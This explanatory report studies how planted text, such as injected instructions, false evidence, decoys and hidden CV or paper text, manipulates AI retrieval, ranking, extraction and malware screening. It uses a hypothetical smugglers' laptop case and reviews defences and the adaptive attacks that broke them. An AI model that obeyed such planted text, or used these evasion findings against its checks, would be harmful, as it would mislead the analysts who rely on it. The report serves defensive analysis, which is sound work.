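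Recommendations are also unusually easy to add to. An invented restaurant can join a list of good ones without contradicting any other source, whereas a false delivery date may conflict with an intercepted email. The subject may also matter. If retrieved, the study's invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the system, but its invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0 to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency, though they did not test this. They also did not test what a model does when a planted claim conflicts with a better source. An agency would most like to know this, since it can compare the channel with the laptop and the mail thread.

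Some of the differences favour the smugglers. In the study, planted text was never more than a few per cent of what a system retrieved, whereas the smugglers write most of their own channel and can repeat a claim every day. They can also guess fairly well what an analyst wants to know. However, they can't watch the agency's searches, and Zhang and colleagues chose their pages by observing what each system retrieved.

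Zhang and colleagues found that excluding sites with publicly written content stopped the attack on Co-STORM. An automatic grader's average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although they doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. A shopper could accept that loss, but an analyst who wants to know what the smugglers are telling the public has to read the channel.

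## Manipulated rankings and extracted facts

Even an accurate summary is of little use if the system has chosen the wrong files to summarise. Most systems score each file or passage by how well it fits the analyst's question and keep the top k, where k is the number that the next reader can handle. On the smugglers' laptop, retrieval keeps 20 of 400,000 passages, and triage might keep 500 of 50,000 files.

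A file is selected if fewer than k others score higher, so an author can change a file's chances by altering either that file or its competitors. A manipulator can move a decoy, meaning a worthless or misleading file, up the ranking, or push a revealing file so far down that nobody reads it.

### The price of a decoy and of a sunk file

If the smugglers get one decoy into the top 500, it displaces the file in 500th place, which the model ranked as the least promising of the 500. The analysts then read 499 real files, and if they recognise the decoy as worthless, they have wasted 0.2 per cent of their reading. A decoy that they believe does more harm, but that harm comes from its false evidence, and its high rank only made them more likely to read it.

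Pushing a file down the ranking can do far more harm. Suppose a letter that gives the next delivery date would have ranked 40th, but planted text makes the model rank it 30,000th. The analysts still read 500 real files, and nothing about the list looks wrong. If no other file gives the date, they miss what they were searching the laptop for. The smugglers could have deleted the letter, but then they could not have used it themselves.

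Decoys can also push a file out of the top 500. A file in place r drops out once 501 − r decoys score above it. Pushing out a letter in 480th place would take only 21 decoys, but pushing out the letter in 40th place would take 461, and analysts who kept opening useless files would soon suspect something.

The agency benefits if several files give the same date. If five files do, and planted text sinks each of them with a probability of 60 per cent, all five sink in about 8 per cent of cases (0.6^5). That assumes independent failures, but one model scores all five, so they would probably sink together more often. Random checks are unlikely to recover a particular file, because a sample of 100 from the 49,500 unread files would include the letter only 0.2 per cent of the time. They are better at revealing large-scale manipulation. If the smugglers had sunk 500 files, the same sample would contain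 at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time.

### A note that hid two photographs

Planted text can hide a file without altering it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues demonstrated this in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), the closest published equivalent of the laptop case. They built a copy of a drive that held two photographs of rhinoceroses, which stood in for incriminating pictures. A text file on the same drive, made to look like the output of an image classifier, said the animals were triceratopses and told the reader to drop the old label.

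The researchers connected a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 12B, to Autopsy, a program for examining seized drives, and asked it whether the case contained any pictures classified as rhinos. It answered no. The note had misled the model, but because it combined false evidence with an instruction, the experiment cannot show which was responsible. The model also could not check the note against the pictures, because its connection to Autopsy passed it only text. When the researchers gave it a way to view the pictures, it reported that the note contradicted them.

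This was a single run, and the model mentioned the note in its answer, so a careful examiner could have caught the error. The trick also worked on two other small models. Across all their tests, Breitinger and colleagues found that planted notes misled larger models less often, and that in many runs the model never opened the note. Models would miss the note even more often on a drive with 50,000 files.

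A note about another file can affect that file's ranking only if the model considers the two together. Some ranking systems score every document separately, so planted text can affect only its own document's score. Others show the model several documents at once and ask which fits the question best, so text in one can change how the others rank. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons of two and four documents and found larger models generally more vulnerable, the opposite of what happened with the planted notes. A larger model may be better both at spotting a trick and at following an instruction, and which ability matters more probably depends on the task.

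The same study found that attacks with a high success rate did not always damage the ranking much. An attack can succeed by putting one irrelevant document above another, which does the reader no harm.

### Whether hostile text gets into the results

Before planted text can affect a model's answer, the system has to retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, published in January 2026, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one hostile document and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Plain hostile text never appeared there. When they put a short string of words fitted to the question by a program in front of the text, the system retrieved it nearly every time in most collections. In the two hardest collections, it typically did so in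 more than 80 per cent of cases once the string was longer.

The result for plain text is less reassuring than it looks, because the planted text was only an order to give a fixed answer. It contained nothing about the subject of the question, so it was unlikely to match it. The smugglers could put their text in a genuine email about a delivery, and the system would retrieve the email for its other contents.

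The result for fitted text is also less alarming than it looks, because the researchers knew the exact question and which model the system used to turn passages into numbers. A string fitted to one small model worked only 10 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model, although strings fitted to the OpenAI model carried over much better. The researchers suspect a real attacker would need to know the model or guess it well. The smugglers don't know the exact question or the agency's software.

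An attack's success also depends on the other documents in the collection, because a hostile document has to score higher than the fifth-best honest one. In a collection of passages from web searches, the fifth-best document had an average similarity score of about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 where it failed. The laptop holds many messages about deliveries, which gives the agency some protection when an analyst asks about them. A question that only three or four files can answer is easier to attack.

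A second study altered documents that already suited the question. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added seven kinds of manipulative text to product descriptions from Amazon's search data. The system retrieved ten descriptions, had a model re-sort them and passed the top five to a model that recommended three products. Earlier studies had given the altered description directly to the recommending model, and so overstated how often such attacks succeed. When the researchers altered the description ranked tenth, the system failed to retrieve it in about a fifth of cases. Descriptions containing crude commands to override the task dropped out most often, in 41 per cent of cases, because the added words weakened their match with the question.

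Although this works against a seller who wants to promote a product, it helps a smuggler who wants to hide a letter. Unrelated text in the letter could push it out of the results even if no model followed any instructions in that text. The study did not test this, and 20 or 30 unrelated words would affect a long letter less than a short product description.

### CVs and scientific papers

Job applications provide the cleanest measurements of ranking by a model, because applicants compete for the same few places. Baxi, Xu and colleagues asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job (*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, 2026). They then added one sentence to one CV and had the models rank the ten again. The sentence either praised the candidate in general terms or told the model to rank the candidate first. In one pool all ten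 candidates had five years' experience, while in a mixed pool five had five years and five had ten. The table shows how many places the altered CV rose on average.

| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Stronger candidate, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
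| Stronger candidate, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weaker candidate, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Weaker candidate, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

A CV can rise by at most 4.5 places on average, because ten equal candidates start at an average rank of 5.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 put the altered CV at or near the top almost every time, and empty praise worked as well as an instruction. GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise but often followed instructions.

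Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick is weaker when candidates differ in quality and only occasionally lifts a weaker candidate over a stronger one. DeepSeek's response to orders does not fit that conclusion. If each of the five weaker candidates had an equal share of the trials, they started no lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places took them to first or second. The candidates differed only in years of experience, and a real CV would give the model more information.

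The effect faded as more candidates used the sentence, and had nearly vanished when about eight in ten did. This is partly arithmetic. If eight CVs out of ten carry the sentence and all eight finish above the other two, each of the eight rises by only one place on average, while the other two fall by four. But most of the eight would still have risen a little, so success rates near zero suggest that the sentence had also stopped influencing the models. Baxi and colleagues did not report how far the candidates without the sentence fell, if they fell at all. That figure matters more to an agency, because the smugglers need only the letter to fall and do not care which decoy comes first.

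Real applicants who hide text in their CVs mostly use a simpler method, planting false evidence or keywords. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1 per cent of them. More than 90 per cent of these texts contained no instruction, only lists of skills, invented experience and similar padding, in tiny print or in the same colour as the page. The study counts all of it as prompt injection. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) found that models generally do not recognise planted words from a search query as manipulation.

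Tests on scientific papers show that the effect of embedded text depends heavily on the scores a model would otherwise give. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that an embedded request for praise raised a model's average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21, perhaps because the ratings had little room to rise. The models tested in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* were generally biased towards acceptance, and many of them accepted more than 95 per cent of papers. When a model already rates most files highly, embedded text has more room to lower a file's rating than to raise it.

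Hidden text can also work in long documents and on commercial products. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a trap that conference organisers could set for reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. The text made chatbots include a telltale phrase in their reviews in up to 84 per cent of cases. The study didn't measure ratings, so it doesn't show how much the same methods could change a score.

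### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

People who write malicious programs want them to get a low score, as the smugglers do for their letter. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, lets customers run small scripts on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, telling AI systems that the script was harmless. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), published in April, reports the test that followed. The researchers scattered similar notices through 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models for a verdict, in a total of 18,400 calls.

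| Scripts | Share the models detected |
|---|---|
| No added assurances, average | 67.3% |
| Assurances make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Assurances make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| File under 500 kilobytes | Nearly 100% |
| File over 3 megabytes | 12–18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few assurances that a script is safe can make a model less likely to catch a malicious file, while a large number make it more likely to. The second half is plausible, since an honest programmer has no reason to insist hundreds of times that a script is safe. But file size could account for much of the difference between 53 and 99 per cent. A handful of comments makes up less than 1 per cent of a file mainly when the file is large, and the models missed most large files anyway. Comments make up more than a quarter mainly when the file is small, and the models caught nearly all small files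 with or without them.

The results for individual models are better evidence, because they compare the same scripts with and without assurances. As few as 20 comments cut the detection rate of one of the cheaper models from 90 to 67 per cent. The rate for one of the leading models hardly changed with small numbers of comments, and rose from 67 to 76 per cent with 1,000. So assurances work on some models, though their effect is less certain than the average suggests. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test can't show how often the models would have flagged a harmless one.

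File size hurt detection the most. Models missed malicious code among thousands of lines of ordinary library code even when the whole file fitted into their context. Three megabytes of plain text is roughly half a million English words, or about several years of a busy group chat. If the date of the next delivery appears once in an export of that chat, a model that scores the whole export may miss it for the same reason, even if the smugglers wrote nothing to mislead the model. Splitting the export into passages would help, provided the system then ranks the passages rather than the whole file.

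With 1,000 assurances in the file, two of the leading models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Triage software that puts unscored files at the bottom of the list would in effect give those files a low score. The language of the assurances also changed the verdict. One model flagged scripts 14 percentage points more often when the assurances were in Russian, and two others were more likely to flag scripts with assurances in Chinese and Arabic than in English. An analytic model with similar biases would rank the smugglers' files partly by language.

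### How a sentence becomes a database entry

A bad ranking affects only one search, but a false entry in a database stays there. Suppose a letter on the laptop contains the sentence "Samir will bring the parts to the northern port on 12 June". The model turns this into a row with a name, a place and a date. The row leaves out who wrote the letter, whether the writer was in a position to know, and that the delivery was only planned. If the smugglers planted the letter to mislead, the row will be false but still match the letter, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

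Models put errors into databases even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 published reports about hacking campaigns. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas most earlier tests had used single sentences or paragraphs. The models had to extract the name of the group, the campaign (the group's name and the starting date), the software flaws the group had used and its method of attack. Precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct facts that the model found. The table gives the range across the three models when they had no examples or extra training.

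| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Group and starting date | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws used | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

A date is what the analyst most wants from the laptop. The models gave the wrong date in about one in six of the cases where they had the right group, assuming an entry counts as correct only when both the group and the date are right. Mezzi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to irrelevant material, since a report on one group often mentions the habits of others. The files on a seized laptop also mention many people, places and dates that have nothing to do with smuggling.

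At 70 per cent precision, 300 of every 1,000 extracted entries are wrong even without planted text. Confidence scores helped little in finding these errors. Mezzi and colleagues derived GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and this differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the kind of fact. Giving the models examples or further training often made the results worse. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 are now old, so their error rates are a poor estimate for current models.

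### ARBITRA and altered reports

An October 2026 study used newer models and also tampered with the reports. Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, describe a system that reads a report about a cyberattack and lists the techniques the attackers used, chosen from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. ARBITRA works in two stages:

1. Three models read the whole report separately, and each proposes techniques. One has learned to quote an exact phrase as evidence, another to rule out similar techniques, and the third to reconstruct the order of events first. The system accepts whatever all three propose.
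2. For every other proposal, the three models argue for and against the claim that the technique is present in the report. A fourth model gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and a formula combines them.

The formula comes from earlier research on argumentation. If the arguments for a claim have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined support is S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the arguments against it combine in the same way into A. The claim's score starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A). For example, two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give S = 0.8, and one opposing argument with a strength of 0.4 gives A = 0.4, so the final score is 0.7. The system accepts any claim that scores at least 0.5.

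Jin and Shin tested it on 31 reports and three altered versions of each. The first version added statements, in the style of an analyst, that credited the attackers with techniques they had not used. The second added sentences from unrelated reports. In the third, a model had reworded the revealing passages to describe the same behaviour without the familiar terms. The test covers false evidence, irrelevant material and concealment, but not indirect prompt injection, because none of the alterations contains instructions to the model. Each cell shows precision, then recall.

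| Version of the reports | ARBITRA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72% / 64% | 34% / 51% | 34% / 56% |
| False statements added | 66% / 58% | 28% / 46% | 27% / 51% |
| Unrelated sentences added | 66% / 55% | 29% / 45% | 28% / 50% |
| Revealing passages reworded | 70% / 55% | 33% / 46% | 32% / 51% |

ARBITRA was the most accurate in every row. Jin and Shin also report that tampering reduced its precision by 7 per cent on average, half the 14 per cent loss of GPT-5.5. These are percentages of each system's precision before tampering, which was more than twice as high for ARBITRA, so both lost about five percentage points. The tampering did roughly as much damage to ARBITRA as to the others, and its advantage was that it made far fewer mistakes to begin with.

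ARBITRA's main weakness was reworded text, which lowered its recall by nine points, compared with five for GPT-5.5, because its models can't debate a technique that none of them has proposed. Omissions are also harder to catch in ranking, where a reader can inspect and reject a decoy but never sees a file that has been pushed too far down the list. People who expect surveillance already use code words, so the smugglers may have reworded their messages long before the agency had a language model.

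The accuracy would probably be lower in an agency's work. ARBITRA's three models had trained on similar reports that covered every technique in the test. On a second collection, where more than half of the hacking groups had never appeared in training, GPT-5.5 found 74 per cent of the facts and ARBITRA only 48 per cent, although ARBITRA's precision was still higher. An analyst looking for an unknown supplier would face the same problem, because the supplier's name would not be in the training data.

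The formula also has a possible weakness because it treats arguments as independent. Three arguments with a strength of 0.4 each give a support of 0.78 even if all three rest on the same sentence. The fourth model may give them lower strengths because of the overlap, but the formula does not require this.

### One letter counted three times

ARBITRA checks whether a report supports an entry, but not whether the report is true. Checking that usually takes a second source, and a database can make one source look like several. The model extracts Samir's name and the date from the letter. A neighbouring office copies the entry but not the reference to the letter. Another model uses the letter to write a summary, somebody files the summary, and the system later extracts Samir's name from that too. An analyst who searches for Samir now finds three matching entries from three places, all based on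 the same letter.

Treating copies as independent reports can mislead an analyst whose reasoning is otherwise sound. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Samir is the courier, and that a report naming him is four times as likely if he is the courier as if he isn't. One report raises the chance to 50 per cent. A second independent report raises it to 80 per cent, and a third to 94 per cent. But if all three entries come from the same letter, the second and third add no evidence, and the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

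Intelligence services knew this problem, which they call circular reporting, long before language models existed. Models make it worse because they produce far more summaries and entries than people did, and they word each one differently, so a search for duplicates will not find them. An entry can also remain after the investigation ends. Jin and Shin warn that an unsupported entry can pollute a knowledge base that later systems treat as trusted, and Breitinger and colleagues list contaminating a shared store as a way to affect future, unrelated cases. Neither study tested how far a false entry spreads.

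The smugglers can add to the effect by repeating the claim about Samir on their public channel, where a research agent may pick it up as readily as a false restaurant tip. If the analyst can still trace two of the entries to the letter and the third to the group's own posts, she can tell that all three come from one interested party. Scoring each source's credibility can't correct the count once the database no longer records which source each entry came from.

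## Marking, training and filtering as defences

Developers mark documents and train analytic models so that the models ignore planted instructions, and they use detectors and cleaning software to keep those instructions out of the models' context. These defences do little about false evidence, such as a letter that gives the wrong delivery date.

### Marking documents as data

The simplest defence is a sentence in the operator's instructions telling the model not to obey anything in the document. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested this at Microsoft along with three ways of making a document look different from the instructions around it. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking marks the whole text by replacing every space with an unusual character. Encoding rewrites the document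 in a scheme such as base64, which produces a string of letters and digits that a capable model can still read.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents containing simple instructions to reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed these instructions in roughly 50 to 60 per cent of its summaries. The warning sentence left that rate almost unchanged, and delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead of summarising them, the rate was 8 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. The abstract's claim that spotlighting reduces the rate to below 2 per cent therefore fits encoding better than datamarking.

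Datamarking did not make GPT-3.5-Turbo worse on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. None of the four tests involved translation, so an agency would have to check whether marking worsens the translation of, for example, a letter written in Arabic.

Hines and colleagues warned that an author who learns which delimiters a system uses can copy them, so that part of the document appears to lie outside it. Software can prevent this by removing any copies of the mark from the document first. Another remedy is to change the delimiters for every request, which Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, tested. Suppose the software picks one of n pairs of delimiters at random. A hostile text that guesses the pair correctly always works, and one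 that guesses wrongly still works with probability p. The chance of success is then

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × p

With 100 pairs of delimiters and a p of 5 per cent, P is 5.95 per cent. A million pairs would only reduce it to about 5 per cent, because changing the delimiters does not stop texts that work without copying them. In tests with 1,200 hostile texts of types described in earlier research, the success rate ranged from 1.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 8.2 per cent for Llama 3. The paper's claim that the method stops more than 98 per cent of attacks across models was true of only two of the four models tested.

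Marking is meant to show the model where text came from, but it may work more by disrupting familiar attack phrases. For *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers inserted a mark after every eight characters of an email. They concluded that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, so the model failed to recognise the phrases as instructions. They expected the defence to be weaker in some languages. If they are right, an agency would need to test marking separately in each language it collects.

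Newer models seem to gain little from marking. *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. The table shows the attack success rate for four of the models.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |

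All four also completed more of their ordinary tasks with spotlighting. The gain was about 11 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and between one and four points for the others. An agency therefore has little reason not to mark its documents, but it shouldn't expect much protection from doing so.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text in a document has no authority. Developers plant instructions in thousands of training documents and adjust the model's parameters until it carries out the original request despite them. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are two well-known research versions of this method. The Meta SecAlign paper reports an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for AI agents.

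The training can only use attacks that the developers thought of or their software generated. The model may then learn to recognise those attacks without learning the general rule, as Ye and colleagues concluded from their work on role confusion.

Such training could also lead a model to leave out commands that an analyst would want to see. Tests usually count an answer as safe if the model completes the user's task and does not do what the planted text asked, so a summary that omitted the buyer's order to burn the list would pass. An agency would have to test whether its model reports commands as well as whether it disobeys them.

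### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that reads a document before the main model does and estimates how likely the document is to contain an injection. If this estimate is above a set threshold, the software blocks the document. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on both harmless text and known attacks. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor. Detectors are popular because they work with any main model and need no changes to it.

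Two other designs depend on something the attacker does not know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the document has probably interfered. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the document. MELON would not help with an analytic model that only writes summaries, because such a model takes no actions to compare.

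### How the defences did against adaptive attacks

Most of these defences had done well against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they ran a program that proposed hostile texts, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

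Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal with users who try to make a model produce harmful material. The table covers the other 10, which deal with prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
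| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The developers of most of the 12 defences had previously reported attack success rates near zero. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1 per cent. The rate for Meta SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 per cent, which is the clearest comparison because both figures come from the same set of tasks.

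The attacks on the trained models mostly imitated messages from the operator's own system, even though the training was meant to prevent that kind of confusion about sources. The detectors failed because many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office procedure. A threshold low enough to catch those texts would also have flagged a great deal of harmless text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

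On a subset of the scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Some contestants succeeded despite receiving little feedback from the system they were attacking.

### What the adaptive tests prove

The study shows that blocking most of a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. An agency should therefore ask a vendor who tried to break its product, how long they spent and whether they knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues add that even when a good test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove the defence is secure.

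The study tested only 12 defences, so it doesn't show that every possible defence will fail. Its authors caution against using the results to compare the defences, because each faced different tasks. The study describes spotlighting as special tokens around a block of text. This is delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues advised against using, so the spotlighting result is weaker evidence about the other versions, datamarking and encoding.

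The percentages also don't estimate how often the smugglers would succeed. They come from a long search with ample computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. When they attacked the detectors, their program also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, but the smugglers will never see the score that the agency's detector gives a file on the laptop.

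The smugglers might get a score from a copy of the detector. Anyone can download PromptGuard or PIGuard and practise on it, so if the agency uses a public detector without changes, the smugglers can rehearse under almost the same conditions as the researchers did. A detector that the agency built itself and kept secret would prevent this, although the results for MELON suggest that secrecy offers limited protection. The program broke MELON in 76 per cent of cases without using any information about how MELON worked, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the run that mattered.

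### How well current models resist

Models have improved since the study, but the published figures vary widely. In OpenAI's own tests in October 2026, indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87 per cent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the contest that Dziemian described, reports 8,648 successes in about 271,000 attempts, or 3.2 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across models, and depended more on a model's developer and training method than on its general ability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports a much higher average of 19.6 per cent.

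These figures measure different things. A contestant had to make the model take a harmful action and conceal it from the user, which is harder than making it misbehave openly. *INFUSE* counted a run as a success if a language model judged that the attack had compromised the agent. A simpler automatic check put the average success rate at 15.4 per cent. One of the benchmark's lowest rates, 3.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut off many of the runs, and *INFUSE* warns against reading it as evidence of resistance.

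Test results also depend on the attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and had an automated attacker insert hostile text into each. Gray Swan had trained this attacker against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. An attacker trained on one family of models will probably be less effective against others, which could make those models look safer than they are.

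Some tests cover a whole product, not just a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that its injection tests include the product's fallback behaviour. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. An agency that ran only the newer model on its own machines could not assume the same results.

Progress has also been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but that it ranked between two earlier Anthropic models in tests of coding and of operating a computer.

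These tests mostly measure whether an agent takes a harmful action, not whether it writes a misleading summary. A document that fails to make a model send out a file may still influence what the model writes.

### A low rate and many attempts

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many times, as with the 100 planted files considered earlier. Attacks on the most resistant model in the contest succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, 139 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. For the least resistant model, with a rate of 8.5 per cent, eight attempts would be enough.

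VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that real attempts are not independent. When the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts the rate had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Independent attempts at 17.8 per cent would have made success practically certain long before the 200th, so some of the test cases must have been easy to attack while others withstood all 200 attempts. In a restricted coding task, all 200 attempts failed, which suggests that the task an agency gives its model may matter as much as the model.

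The smugglers can make most of their attempts in private and plant only the successful texts on the laptop. Suppose they try 1,000 texts on a public model and five work. The average success rate of 0.5 per cent includes the 995 failures, so it doesn't measure the chance that the five planted texts will work on the agency's model. That chance depends on how well they transfer from one model to another.

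The contest paper found that texts that had worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models in 44 to 81 per cent of cases, while texts that had worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The smugglers would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model they can get, and an agency would be unwise to rely on a model weaker than the public ones.

The transfer figures probably overstate what the smugglers could achieve, because contestants could see the whole conversation between the user and the model, including the effect of their own text. The smugglers cannot see this, so a text that depends on the analyst's question or on the other documents in the context could fail even on the model they practised with.

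### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A file that hides text from human readers gives a defender something to look for besides its wording. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, presents a tool that compares the text a program extracts from a PDF or web page with the text a person would see. It works in four steps:

1. The tool extracts the text and looks for passages that resemble a list of typical instructions to AI systems.
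2. For each such passage, it makes a picture of the part of the page where the passage should appear.
3. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of writing into text, reads the picture.
4. If suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture, the tool reports them as hidden.

The tool doesn't need to know how the author hid the text, because words that are white on white, outside the edge of the page or underneath an image are all missing from the picture of the page. OCR can read print too faint for a person to notice, so Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas before reading them.

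It found the hidden text in all 26 test documents that Murray made, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, most of them CVs and scientific papers. It correctly did not flag six documents in which the instructions were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, it wrongly flagged three, a false alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent, and flagged no others.

The false-alarm rate is impressive, but the perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks. Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for typical phrases, and the tool uses a list of similar phrases. A document with unusual wording would probably have escaped both the search and the tool. The tool also found no hidden instructions in the conference papers, although the organisers had earlier reported them in some accepted papers. The authors may have removed the instructions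 by then, or the tool may have missed them.

The tool would also have ignored the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz, which was hidden but not an instruction to an AI. An agency could skip the first step and report every difference between the page and its text. That would catch a hidden paragraph about a second supplier, but would also report every word the OCR software misread. Two of the three false alarms came from characters outside the English alphabet, so an agency should expect more false alarms in Arabic documents or poor scans.

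Speed is a smaller problem. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one machine would take about 39 days to process 50,000 files, and 100 machines would take less than ten hours. The more important limitation is that the tool looks only for hidden text, so it would miss an instruction in plain sight on page 40 of a manual.

### Five hostile files among 50,000

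Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hostile files are rare. Suppose five of the 50,000 files on the laptop contain planted instructions. A detector catches 90 per cent of hostile files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag 4.5 hostile files on average, because 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and about 500 clean ones, because 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500. The share of alarms that are genuine is

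4.5 / (4.5 + 500) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the detector classifies 99 per cent of all files correctly. The next table shows how that proportion changes with the detector's error rates. The false-alarm rate of 5.7 per cent comes from *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, 0.09 per cent is roughly PhantomLint's, and the other rates are invented.

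| Hostile files caught | Clean files wrongly flagged | Average true alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 500 |
| 90% | 5.7% | 4.5 | 2,850 |
| 90% | 0.09% | 4.5 | 45 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.5 | 500 |

In the first row, an analyst who reads 200 files a day could check the roughly 500 flagged files in two and a half days, compared with a year for the whole laptop. But the chance that the detector has flagged all five hostile files is only 59 per cent (0.9^5), so the agency can't treat the unflagged files as safe. The analyst also has to stay alert through hundreds of false alarms. They need to see the extracted text too, because a hidden instruction will not appear on the page.

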